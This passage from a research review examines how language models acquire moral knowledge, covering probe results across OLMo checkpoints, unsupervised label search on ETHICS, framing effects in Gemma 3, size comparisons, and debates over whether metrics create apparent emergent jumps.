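Both values of z are positive, so the model's verdict is "True" both times. It gets one story right and one wrong, for a score of 50%, which is chance. The model does distinguish the two acts, since z is higher for the expired meat, but a general lean towards "True" hides the difference. Subtracting the average z of 0.55 from both leaves +0.37 and −0.37, which makes both verdicts correct and raises the score to 100%. Under free generation, the model would write neither word at least 97% of the time. A researcher who required half of the probability to fall on the two answers would discard both stories and have no score for this checkpoint.

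Early checkpoints are especially likely to fail in this way. To answer a lettered question, a model must have learned that each letter stands for the option printed next to it, a skill unrelated to morality. Walsh and colleagues found that OLMo-2 1B still struggles with such questions after its main pretraining stage. A curve of moral accuracy based on answer letters might therefore stay flat for all 4 trillion tokens, even though accuracy on the held-out construction test had nearly levelled off by 19 billion, about 200 times earlier. That gap would reflect the model's trouble with answer letters rather than a lack of moral knowledge.

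Scores above chance also need careful interpretation, because a model could get one by making "True" more probable whenever a story contains unpleasant words. Word-only baselines reveal the same shortcut in probing studies.

### No series over checkpoints

No published study appears to track prompted moral judgments across Pythia or OLMo checkpoints on ETHICS, the moral questions in MMLU, or Social IQa, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. Developers may have some of these scores in their training logs. Without published scores, the probe curves for OLMo-2 1B can't be compared with the model's own answers, and nobody knows when in pretraining a base model can first give sound moral judgments.

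Work on very small models doesn't fill this gap. *Mini Minds* (2023) reports ETHICS scores for two of them, but it fine-tuned one on each part of the benchmark for ten epochs and gave the other a few examples, so the two scores measure different things. The best results are on virtue, where only one trait in five fits the scenario, so a model that always answers "no" would score 80% if each trait counts separately.

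### Searching for labels that fit together

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, asked whether finished base models have more moral knowledge than their answers suggest. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. They turned four parts of ETHICS (all but virtue) into true-or-false claims, so guessing scores 50% on each. For justice and deontology, these scores are not comparable with the benchmark's own, which give credit only when every item in a group is right. A model that gets 80% of single items right would get about 41% of groups of four right if its errors were independent.

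Alizadeh and colleagues first asked each model directly, with a prompt that makes a base model behave like an assistant. They then applied Internal Coherence Maximization, a procedure that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to the base model, without using any human answers:

1. A program gives random labels to a small number of items.
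2. It picks an item, either a new one or one that already has a label, and proposes a label for it.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, for example because each of two experiences counts as more pleasant than the other, it tries the consistent combinations.
4. It scores the whole set of labels and keeps the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen, it keeps the change only with some probability, which helps the search escape from poor solutions.
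5. It returns to step 2.

The score rewards labels that the model can predict from one another and penalises contradictions:

score = α Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all other items and their labels) − number of contradictions

x_i is an item, y_i is its label, and α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. To compute each probability, the program puts the other items and their current labels in the prompt as if they were solved examples.

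Take three claims: that it's fine to kick a dog, to steal from a friend, and to share your lunch. The labels false, false, true follow a familiar rule, so the model might give each one a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other two. The logarithms then add up to −0.32. The labels false, true, false follow no obvious rule. If the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the sum is −2.08, and the search will prefer the first set. The reversed set (true, true, false) also follows a rule, so it might get 0.8 for each label and a sum of −0.67. Only the ordinary meaning of "true" and "false" counts against it. (These probabilities are also invented.)

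The search raised accuracy on every part of ETHICS, though by very different amounts:

| Model and test | Asked directly | After the label search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, commonsense | 65% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, deontology and justice | about 58% | about 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, utilitarianism | 52% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, commonsense | 67% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B, utilitarianism | 49% | 60% |

The study's table of datasets lists 1,024 items per part, so the sampling error on a score of 65% is about 1.5 points. The commonsense gains are far larger than that, while the direct scores on utilitarianism are indistinguishable from guessing. The same procedure raised every model to at least 81% on a sample from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments. Llama 3.1 8B had scored only slightly above chance on that sample when asked directly.

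### Whether the search finds knowledge or builds it

The search does not change the model's weights or use any human verdicts. Its labels agree with people's on 86% of a thousand items, which can't be luck, so the weights must already encode something close to the distinction that people draw. The utilitarian results support this. If every coherent set of labels looked like moral knowledge, the search should have done as well on the utilitarian data as on the commonsense data, but it reached only 60% with both of the smaller models.

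But the search also gives the model a long prompt full of labelled examples, which it lacks when a researcher asks directly. These examples may mostly teach the model the answer format and remove its bias towards one answer. Researchers could test this by giving a base model the same number of examples with human labels. If it also reached 86%, the search would have succeeded mainly by replacing a bad prompt with a good one. Alizadeh and colleagues claim to outperform many-shot prompting for both base and chat models, but they list it as a baseline only for chat models.

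In the test of social bias, the search probably creates part of the answer itself. The test combines 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 claims, such as "women have the right to equal pay". Base models made errors on 12.0% of the claims on average, compared with 4.1% after the search. Each statement appears 213 times with only the group changed, so the labels are most coherent when a statement gets the same label for every group. If a model is right about most groups, a search for coherence will tend to correct the rest, even if the model still represents those groups in a biased way.

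Something similar could happen with borderline cases in ETHICS, where an item's label can follow from its resemblance to easier items. The search can also settle on the wrong distinction. Alizadeh and colleagues note that the search works only when the concept is salient to the model, and for many everyday stories "sounds bad" would produce nearly the same labels as "is wrong".

Mistral's 96% needs a further check because its pretraining data may have included some of the answers. ETHICS has been public since 2020, and its longer stories come from a popular Reddit forum. The 96% is also higher than the 93.9% that annotators in India scored on the benchmark's commonsense test.

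Direct questions therefore underestimate these models' knowledge of everyday morality, probably by a lot. The higher scores measure what a model can do with help, and they come only from finished models. Running the search on early checkpoints would be informative, but the results would be hard to interpret because the search relies on a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, which also develops during pretraining. OLMo-2 1B was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, enough for perhaps a hundred short items.

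### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

In their ICML workshop paper *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 4B, looking for a gap between each model's activations and its answers. They used 100 moral dilemmas, half from *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote each in a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. In the sympathetic version of one dilemma, a man who unleashes a mass killing explains why he saw no other way. In the condemning version, a refugee boy describes being killed in it.

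After each version, they compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether the actions were justified. z is now log P(Yes) − log P(No), and the shift for a dilemma is z for the sympathetic version minus z for the condemning one.

| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer (sympathetic or condemning) | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Mean shift in z | +0.04 | +12.18 |
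| 95% interval for the shift | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Dilemmas with a shift towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Highest cosine between framing and answer directions | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The mean shift of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by about 195,000. A few very large shifts raise the mean, but the median shift of 6.83 still multiplies the odds by about 900. In the pretrained model, the framing makes no detectable difference on average, although a probe can tell the versions apart almost as well.

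The last row of the table compares two directions. One runs from the average activations for the condemning versions to those for the sympathetic ones, and the other favours "Yes" over "No" in the model's output. In the pretrained model they are nearly perpendicular at every layer. After instruction tuning they partly align, most strongly at layer 25 of 34. Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning connects an existing representation of framing to the verdict.

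They also tested the connection by intervening on the instruction-tuned model. First they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Copying layer 20 activations from the condemning version into a run on the sympathetic version produced 89% of the natural difference in verdict, and copying in the other direction produced 52%. They also replaced the output of ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) with its average over the dataset. This removed 59% of the shift, while doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads made little difference. The verdict shifted in the expected direction in all ten instruction-tuned models tested, which ranged from 2B to 32B parameters.

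### How much the null result shows

The evidence about the instruction-tuned model is good. The evidence that framing has no causal effect in the pretrained model is weaker, because Konrad and colleagues report patching and head replacement only for the tuned model. They infer the lack of an effect in the pretrained model from the absence of a shift and the low cosine similarity.

The framing direction could have a causal effect even without a shift. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that splitting the change in a model's activations into perpendicular parts gives effects that approximately add up to the effect of the whole. The total can therefore be near zero if one part moves the answer towards "Yes" and the rest move it away. Patching only the framing direction in the pretrained model would show whether this happens.

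A more ordinary explanation is that the pretrained model was not answering the question. The width of the published interval implies that the pretrained model's shifts typically varied by about 0.6 between dilemmas, compared with about 14 for the tuned model. Its preference between "Yes" and "No" hardly responded to the text, as would be expected from the failure in the worked example. Konrad and colleagues do not report how much probability the two words received, whether a few solved examples would have changed the result, or whether the model's answers differ between plainly good and plainly terrible acts.

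A loading error might also explain the low cosines in the pretrained model. Konrad and colleagues warn that the standard way of loading Gemma 3 can silently fill the output weights with random numbers, which makes the cosine look like noise at every layer. They used their own software to avoid this, but their results for the pretrained model still look like noise. The highest of the 34 cosines is 0.05, which is unremarkable when the values for random directions typically differ from zero by about 0.02. A standard test of how well the loaded model predicts ordinary text would show whether the weights loaded correctly.

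The probe result has limits. The two versions of a dilemma often differ in narrator and vocabulary, probe accuracy is at least 0.85 at every layer, and the paper gives no word-only baseline. An earlier version of the project, *Shingeki no Features*, reports a peak accuracy of 80% after controlling for writing style. Recognising whether a narrator is sympathetic is also different from knowing whether an act is wrong, and a model that changes its verdict because the narrator changed may be a worse judge than one that doesn't.

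### Other evidence from base models

Two other studies suggest that base models make some use of moral distinctions. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measures how much patching individual attention heads changes a model's output on pairs of moral sentences. Instruction tuning reduced the total effect by 48% in Llama 3.2 1B and 46% in Qwen2.5 3B, and changed it by −14% to +20% in the three largest models compared. The distribution of the effect across heads changed little. In these small models, then, the output depended more on the patched activations before instruction tuning than after it, which is roughly the opposite of the Gemma result.

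The paper also warns that raw effects are misleading, because a larger effect on moral pairs may not come from their moral content. It therefore shows that differences between moral sentences affect a base model's output, but it does not show that the output depends on a representation of right and wrong.

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* covers 13 models and six moral systems, and finds a small set of directions that affect how strongly a model endorses an act. These directions are recoverable in base models, and supervised fine-tuning, an early part of instruction tuning, reshapes them. This is consistent with Konrad and colleagues' claim that the representation comes first, but it suggests that later training adjusts what already exists rather than first connecting the representation to the model's output. Recovering a direction in a base model still doesn't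 prove that the model uses it. Interventions on instruction-tuned models, including the three in *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), can't settle this either, although a direction for the style of moral reasoning had a large effect on the output there.

### Causal tracing on Olmo 3 7B

The only intervention on moral sentences across pretraining checkpoints is in an appendix to the June paper. It uses causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to locate factual knowledge. The original method adds noise to part of the input so that the model no longer gives the right output, restores the original activations at one layer, and measures how much of the output returns. Reblitz-Richardson adapted this to the 240 moral-word pairs and applied it to three checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B.

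| Step | Tokens | Mean effect | Layer with the largest effect | Layer with the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 5 | 0 |
| 705,000 | 3.0 trillion | 7.84 | 5 | 19 (from step 668,000) |
| 1,413,814 | 5.9 trillion | 7.95 | 0 | 10 |

Reblitz-Richardson reports that the influence of moral information appears to rise from none at the start of training to a great deal by the middle, but calls this result uncontrolled and exploratory and does not use it to support the paper's conclusions. The main reason is that the experiment has no comparison with non-moral sentences. An untrained network produces nearly the same output however its activations are changed, while any trained network responds to changes in its input, so non-moral sentences would probably show the same rise.

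The findings about layers are no more reliable. By mid-training many layers have a probe accuracy near 1.0, so which one scores highest depends on the probe's random starting weights. Reblitz-Richardson also notes that causal tracing is sensitive to the size of the intervention. Within a single pass through the network, activations flow only from early layers to later ones, so the appendix's suggestion that the model stores moral information in its middle layers and uses it in early ones can't be literally true. A large effect at layer 0 more likely occurs because the identity of the words enters there, so restoring it restores everything that follows.

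Even with good controls, checkpoints this far apart could not show when the change happened. Nearly all of it happens before the second checkpoint, and the effect grows by only 1.4% over the remaining half of the run.

### Readable and usable knowledge

A model that fails with one prompt may still be able to use its moral knowledge with another, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the label search. A successful prompt, with controls for shortcuts, shows that the model can use the knowledge by that point in training, but a better prompt might have worked at an earlier checkpoint.

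OLMo-2 1B's activations separate better acts from worse ones within the first 10 billion tokens or so, but its output might begin to reflect the difference at almost any later point in pretraining, or not at all. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found an "evil" direction in Olmo 3 7B that could affect the model's stories early in pretraining, but they amplified it artificially, and writing a cruel character is a different task from judging one.

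Reblitz-Richardson's 200 contextual pairs could narrow the range for OLMo-2 1B. A researcher could follow every sentence with the same words, such as "Everyone who heard about it thought this was", and compare the probabilities of "kind" and "cruel". The two sentences in a pair differ by only a word or two, so subtracting one result from the other would cancel any general bias towards "kind". The test also would not depend on the model's ability to use answer letters. Repeating it at all 37 early checkpoints would give a curve of the model's prompted judgments to compare with the probe curve, which came from the same sentences. To test whether those judgments depend on what the probe found, the researcher could remove the probe's direction from the activations and compare the effect with that of removing a sentiment direction or a random one.

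## Comparing models of different sizes

A series of checkpoints shows how a model of fixed size changes as it trains on more text. Comparing finished models of different sizes often doesn't isolate the effect of more parameters, because developers train the larger ones on more tokens, as with OLMo 2. Developers may also use newer methods and more careful tuning for the larger models, so a trend across such models reflects all of these changes together.

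### ETHICS scores in 2020

When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ETHICS, they compared models that differed in size, training text or both. They fine-tuned four models that had learned to fill in missing words, gave GPT-3 a few examples in its prompt, and added a baseline that averages the fixed vectors of the words in the text.

| Model | Parameters (approximate) | Average score | Average on the hard test |
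|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Word averaging | | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3, few examples | 175B | 39.3% | 32.3% |
| BERT-base | 110M | 51.6% | 24.0% |
| BERT-large | 340M | 56.1% | 27.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 68.0% | 44.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 235M | 71.0% | 47.9% |

BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base, and its average is 4.5 points higher. RoBERTa-large has the same architecture as BERT-large, but its developers trained it on about ten times as much text, and it averages another 11.9 points higher. Each doubling of size corresponds to a gain of 2.8 points, and each doubling of text to a gain of 3.6. On the hard test, the gains are 2.3 and 4.9. These estimates are rough, because each comes from one pair of models and RoBERTa's developers also changed the training method. They suggest that text mattered at least as much as size.

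A large amount of training text was not enough by itself either. The word-averaging baseline used vectors trained on 840 billion tokens, compared with about 3 billion for BERT, but scored only nine points above guessing. ALBERT-xxlarge had the best average score despite having fewer parameters than BERT-large. It reuses the same weights at every layer, and its layers are very wide, so it does far more computation per text than one would expect from its parameter count.

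GPT-3 is about 500 times the size of BERT-large but scored 17 points lower on the normal test. GPT-3 had only a few examples to learn the task from, while BERT-large had thousands. On the hard test, GPT-3's score fell by 7 points and BERT-large's by 28, which put GPT-3 ahead. Part of BERT-large's lead on the normal test therefore probably came from cues in the benchmark's training examples.

However, Hendrycks and colleagues built the hard test with a filter that removes items with easy surface cues. Word averaging scored 42.6% on the utilitarianism items and 44.0% on the commonsense items, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the surface cues in many of the remaining items must point to the wrong answer. This hurts models that learned those cues during fine-tuning more than a model that never trained on the benchmark.

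### Pleasantness in embeddings

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this knowledge a model has without fine-tuning. They used the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, where the task is to pick the more pleasant of two situations. In one pair, a new toothbrush has soft bristles in one situation and hurts the narrator's gums in the other.

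An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a whole text. Freire and colleagues computed embeddings for all the training scenarios and applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction perpendicular to it along which they vary most, and so on. These directions are the principal components, and PCA finds them without using any labels. For a pair of scenarios S and T, the researchers computed

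φ(S, T) = P(H(S)) − P(H(T))

where H gives a scenario's embedding and P gives its position along the chosen components. A logistic classifier then used φ to predict which scenario people found more pleasant. With a single component, this classifier has almost nothing to learn from the labels except which end of the direction is the pleasant one.

With one component, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 ordered 73.9% of the test pairs correctly, close to the 74.6% that BERT-large reached after fine-tuning on the whole training set. With 300 components, the best model reached 81.84%, about the same as the 81.9% that ALBERT-xxlarge scored after fine-tuning.

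Pleasantness shows up in the first component partly because of the dataset. Crowd workers wrote the scenarios to differ in pleasantness, so it is one of the main ways they vary. In a random collection of sentences, the first component might separate news from fiction instead. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of dataset is itself a kind of supervision.

They tested 14 models from four families: Microsoft's DeBERTa, SentenceTransformers, OpenAI's GPT-3 embedding models, and Cohere. With 300 components, accuracy never fell as size increased within a family. With one component, DeBERTa's accuracy did fall. An earlier write-up, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), reports that DeBERTa's accuracy with ten components rose with size but dropped for the largest model.

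The number of components matters because PCA ranks directions by how much the embeddings vary along them, not by how useful they are for the task. Suppose pleasantness is the first component in a small model. A larger model might encode pleasantness more accurately, but its embeddings might vary even more by whether a scene takes place at work or at home, making pleasantness the second component. The larger model would then score much lower on a test that uses only the first component, despite encoding pleasantness better. With 300 components, the classifier can use pleasantness even when it isn't the first component. Freire and colleagues suggested overfitting as the reason for the drop at ten components, but a classifier with about ten weights and 14,000 training pairs has little capacity to overfit.

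"Nondecreasing" is also a modest claim, because it allows a curve that is flat from some size onwards. The earlier write-up found that accuracy stopped improving beyond 10 to 50 components. Most of these models are not base models, because OpenAI trained its embedding models to give related texts similar embeddings, and the SentenceTransformers models went through similar training. DeBERTa comes closest to pure pretraining, and only its trend changes direction depending on the number of components.

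### Moral foundations in seven base models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* includes seven base models: Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B, Qwen3-30B, and Mistral 7B. The study covers five moral foundations, leaving out liberty. For each foundation, it subtracts a model's average activations on breaches of social convention from its average activations on moral violations, using about 200 short scenarios of each kind. It then tests whether Reddit posts that people labelled with that foundation lie further along the resulting direction than posts about social norms.

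This test is demanding because the directions come from one kind of text and are tested on another. It also uses conventional wrongs, such as odd manners, as the comparison, rather than neutral sentences like "She greeted the woman". Scores are well below the maximum, so differences between model sizes can show.

All 35 combinations of model and foundation have an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) above 0.55. That is a low threshold, since an AUC of 0.55 corresponds to about 54% accuracy under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the harm directions. The study also reports each combination at its best layer, after discarding layers where the direction points the wrong way, so even a weak or accidental relationship would tend to score above 0.5. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would show how high the best layer scores by chance.

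Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models, separates the foundations best, with a mean AUC of 0.661 (about 62% accuracy). The larger Qwen2.5 models separate them less well, and the direction is reversed in many of their middle layers. In Llama 3.1, size has little effect on separation. Larger size may make the directions slightly more stable, since they are reversed in 33% of layers in the 8B base model and 25% in the 70B.

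Qwen2.5-32B may still encode as much moral knowledge as Qwen2.5-7B, because a single direction, like a single principal component, only tests whether the knowledge takes one particular form. The study also uses the activations of each post's last token, which a model needs for predicting what comes next, and a larger model may store less of the post's overall content there. Training probes on labelled Reddit posts and comparing their accuracy across model sizes would be a fairer test of how much each model encodes. The result does show that moral content does not automatically become easier to read as models grow, which agrees with the small differences that Reblitz-Richardson found between OLMo-2 1B and 7B.

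### Prompted verdicts from LLaMA models

*Denevil* (2023) reports prompted moral judgments for several of Meta's LLaMA models and for Vicuna, a set of chat models built on LLaMA. It gives accuracy and F1 for each of five foundations. F1 combines two things: how many of the items that a model puts in a class belong there, and how many of the items that belong there it finds. Averaging over the foundations gives:

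| Model | Type | Mean accuracy | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | Base | 81.2% | 86.4% |
| LLaMA 65B | Base | 75.3% | 86.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | Chat | 75.6% | 90.8% |
| Vicuna 33B | Chat | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | Chat | 89.6% | 91.0% |

The larger of the first two LLaMA models scores six points lower than the smaller on accuracy, but their F1 scores are equal. The larger Vicuna model scores seven points higher than the smaller on accuracy and seven points lower on F1.

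LLaMA 65B probably has lower accuracy than the 30B model because more of its replies were unusable. On care, its accuracy is 71.25% and its F1 is 85.39%. If both scores covered the same answers, and F1 has its usual definition, the model would have to have correctly identified violations (or whichever class F1 counts) in 84% of all items, yet it was right on only 71%. The scores are consistent if accuracy counts unusable replies as errors and F1 excludes them. On that reading, LLaMA 65B judged about as well as the 30B model when it gave a verdict.

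Size therefore has no consistent effect here, and the comparison between two sizes depends on how researchers treat missing answers. Chat training had a clearer effect, raising Llama 2 70B by nine points on both measures.

### A scaling law for Moral Machine dilemmas

The broadest comparison of sizes uses mostly models that have had such training. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters on dilemmas from the Moral Machine. This online experiment collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

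Takemoto gave each standard model 10,000 scenarios, and 5,000 to models that write out their reasoning first, because they take longer. The scenarios vary nine factors, including the age, number and social status of the people involved and whether they are crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto computed the average change in the probability of being spared when only that factor changes. If being young instead of old raises the probability by 0.3 on average, the value for age is 0.3. The nine values form a list for each model, m, and there is a matching list for people, h. The distance between them is

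D = √ Σ (m_i − h_i)²

A model that misses the human value by 0.30 on every factor has a distance of 0.90.

Across the 75 configurations, distance falls with size S roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

with a standard error of 0.01 on the exponent. Multiplying the size by ten multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.10) = 0.79, a cut of about 21%. The model with a distance of 0.90 would come down to about 0.71, for example by missing each human value by 0.24. Halving the distance requires a factor k with k^(−0.10) = 0.5, so k = 2^10 = 1,024. That factor is very sensitive to the exponent. At 0.08 it would be about 5,800, and at 0.12, the value from Takemoto's fullest analysis, about 320. Over the study's entire range of sizes, a factor of 3,700, the fitted curve falls by 56%.

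The fit has an R² of 0.50, so size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance. In Takemoto's simplest regression with family differences, a typical model's distance differs from the prediction by a factor of about 1.24, which is as much as a tenfold change in size would produce.

Takemoto prefers the power law to a logarithmic curve, which has an R² of 0.47. That choice is less secure because the two R² values are not directly comparable. The power law's value measures the fit to the logarithm of the distance, while the logarithmic curve's measures the fit to the distance itself. Both curves describe gradual improvement, with no size at which the models suddenly start to agree with people. Takemoto calls the trend "systematic emergence", but it is much closer to the hypothesis of smooth growth.

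### What the distance measures

A model can get closer to the human values without learning anything about morality. The prompt asks the model to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2", according to *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), whose method Takemoto followed. A model that picks at random has values near zero on all nine factors, and so does one that always picks the first case, provided the order of the cases is random. Either model's distance from the human values is about the same as the distance from zero to those values. Some of the improvement with size may therefore come from reading long scenarios correctly and answering consistently.

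Extended reasoning seems to provide some of the same benefit as larger size. Takemoto found that models that reason before answering give answers closer to people's, especially when the models are small. If the regression measures size in billions of parameters, as the paper's list of models does, reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% at 1B, 9% at 100B and not at all at around 550B. Working through a scenario presumably helps a model more when it has trouble following the scenario.

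Some of the human values are also not norms that people would defend. Participants tended to spare people of higher status over those of lower status, and fit people over large ones. A chat model trained to treat people equally would therefore be further from the human values. The distance measures how closely a model resembles the average participant in a disproportionately Western sample, not whether it knows norms such as that a judge should not take bribes.

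### How many of the 75 are base models

Takemoto does not say how many of the 75 are base models, and the list of models has no column for this. Takemoto gave priority to instruction-tuned or chat versions, explaining that base models often answer such prompts unreliably. Few of the 75 are therefore likely to be base models, so the law mainly describes the combined effect of pretraining and later tuning. The earlier study also mixed base models with models tuned for dialogue.

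The effects of size and tuning are hard to tell apart in tuned models. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, tuning changed the moral directions differently in each model family. In Llama 3.1 8B it made care much easier to separate from social norms, while in Qwen2.5-7B it made all five foundations harder to separate. A trend across tuned models could therefore be steeper or flatter than the trend across their base models.

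Takemoto controlled for some of the other differences. The exponent holds when each model family gets its own baseline and slope, and release date does not improve the prediction. But Takemoto notes that 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there is too little variation in date to detect an effect easily. The sizes of the proprietary models are outside estimates. The 75 configurations also include several versions of DeepSeek V3 and some models both with and without reasoning. Treating such closely related configurations as independent understates the standard error.

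A second study of mostly tuned models found almost no difference between sizes. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas and scored their explanations for their answers on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from stage 1 (avoiding punishment) to stage 6 (universal ethical principles). All 13 averaged between 5.00 and 6.00, and an 8B model scored higher (5.17) than a 32B model (5.00).

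Every model scored in the top two stages, which leaves little room for the scale to show an effect of size. Among the seven models for which the paper gives a size, size and stage have a rank correlation of 0.64. This suggests that larger models tend to reach higher stages, but seven models are too few to rule out chance. Chat training rewards explanations that appeal to rights and principles, so the scores may reflect style more than what the models know.

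### The missing Pythia scores

Pythia would avoid most of these problems, because its models share the same training text and had no later tuning. No published study appears to report moral benchmark scores across the Pythia sizes. *Ethics Probes*, an online repository, has probes trained on ethics datasets for the 6.9B model, but one model size is not enough to show a trend. EleutherAI's released evaluation files for Pythia cover MMLU, whose 57 subjects include two on morality, so a researcher could make a first comparison across sizes without running any models.

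Biderman and colleagues ran general tests on the finished models, and the results show what to expect from such a comparison. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. In WinoGrande and WSC, it chooses which of two things an ambiguous word refers to.

| Size | LAMBADA | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.185 | 0.528 | 0.365 |
| 160M | 0.328 | 0.531 | 0.365 |
| 410M | 0.516 | 0.537 | 0.567 |
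| 1B | 0.562 | 0.537 | 0.365 |
| 1.4B | 0.616 | 0.573 | 0.365 |
| 2.8B | 0.647 | 0.594 | 0.385 |
| 6.9B | 0.673 | 0.609 | 0.365 |
| 12B | 0.705 | 0.639 | 0.548 |

The Pythia models' scores change with size in a different way on each of three benchmarks. LAMBADA scores rise steadily and then more slowly. WinoGrande scores stay just above chance up to 1B and then start to climb, which looks like an ability that appears at 1.4B. WSC scores are exactly 0.365 at five of the eight sizes, almost certainly because those models give the same answer to every question. The same could easily happen on a moral test with yes-or-no answers, and its scores would then not measure moral knowledge at any Pythia size.

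The format of Moral Scenarios, one of MMLU's two moral subjects, further complicates the comparison. Each question describes two unrelated acts, such as wearing a fake mustache to a costume party and watering a neighbour's lawn for pay, and asks which are clearly wrong. The four lettered options cover the four possible combinations. A model has to judge both acts correctly and then match the pair of verdicts to a letter. A model that fails at either step scores about 25%.

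### How scoring can create a jump

ETHICS scores justice and deontology in groups of four, and a model gets credit only if it classifies all four items correctly. If it classifies each item correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole group right with probability p⁴. A curve of group scores across model sizes therefore has a different shape from a curve of per-item accuracy.

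| Accuracy on single items | Share of groups of four fully correct |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |

If five models were each ten times the size of the one before, and accuracy on single items rose by 10 points at each step, their item scores would form a straight line. Their group scores would rise by 7 points at the first step and 25 at the last, so a researcher who saw only the group scores might conclude that moral knowledge rises sharply in the largest models.

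Scoring in groups widens the gap between models in the published ETHICS results. The justice task gives credit only when a model gets all four items in a group right. BERT-base scored 26.0% on it and ALBERT-xxlarge 59.9%, a gap of 34 points. Taking the fourth root gives about 71% and 88% on single items, a gap of 17. GPT-3 scored 15.2% on justice and 73.3% on commonsense morality, but much of that difference comes from the scoring, because 15.2% on groups corresponds to about 62% on single items.

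These conversions assume that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. The four claims in a justice group, two reasonable and two unreasonable, can differ by only a few words. A model that ignores those words and gives all four the same label gets half the items right but none of the groups. Group scoring is meant to catch this by measuring whether a model responds to the words that make the moral difference. That is closer to what the benchmark is meant to test, so the group curve isn't simply a distorted version of the item curve.

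A cutoff can create a sharper jump than group scoring does. In the earlier example of the neighbour's dog, the model scored 50% because it leaned towards "True" by 0.55, while the two stories lay only 0.37 to either side of that. If that distance grew slowly with model size while the lean stayed the same, the score would stay at 50% until the distance passed 0.55, then jump to 100%. Across a thousand stories of varying difficulty, the change would be spread over a range of sizes, but it could still be much steeper than the growth in how well the model distinguishes between stories.

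### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew wide attention to abilities that appear only in larger models. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that no one could have predicted them by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. Their many examples included arithmetic and multi-step reasoning.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. As with the groups of four, a five-digit sum counts as correct only if every digit is correct. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size. They also deliberately produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing all-or-nothing metrics.

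A 2024 paper by Schaeffer and other colleagues limits this argument. It found that multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from model size even when researchers know how probable the correct answer becomes, because accuracy also depends on how the probabilities of the wrong answers change. For example, larger models could give "wrong" a steadily higher probability as a verdict on theft but still choose "fine" because its probability also rises.

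The other result, from Zhengxiao Du and colleagues in 2024, is a more direct reply. They compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value and then rose, even with metrics that give partial credit. So the choice of metric does not explain every jump, and a smooth curve on one moral test would not rule out a threshold on another.

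Existing results don't yet show a jump in moral knowledge with model size. The group scores on ETHICS come from a handful of dissimilar models, and Takemoto's distances fall gradually. If someone finds a jump across the Pythia sizes, the first check would be to compare the probabilities of the right and wrong verdicts on each item. If the jump remains, the scores could then be plotted against loss, because Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss performed about equally well on their tasks, even when one was larger and had trained on less text. If moral scores followed the same pattern, they would depend on size only because larger models predict text better.

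## Moral knowledge and general language competence

A model that understands more of what it reads should do better on moral questions for that reason alone. For example, it has to know what keeping, returning and owning are to recognise that keeping a stranger's lost wallet is worse than returning it. Moral knowledge might therefore be a by-product of language competence, the hypothesis written earlier as M = f(G). The largest body of evidence on this hypothesis comes from comparing the moral and general test scores of fully trained models.

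### General ability as one number

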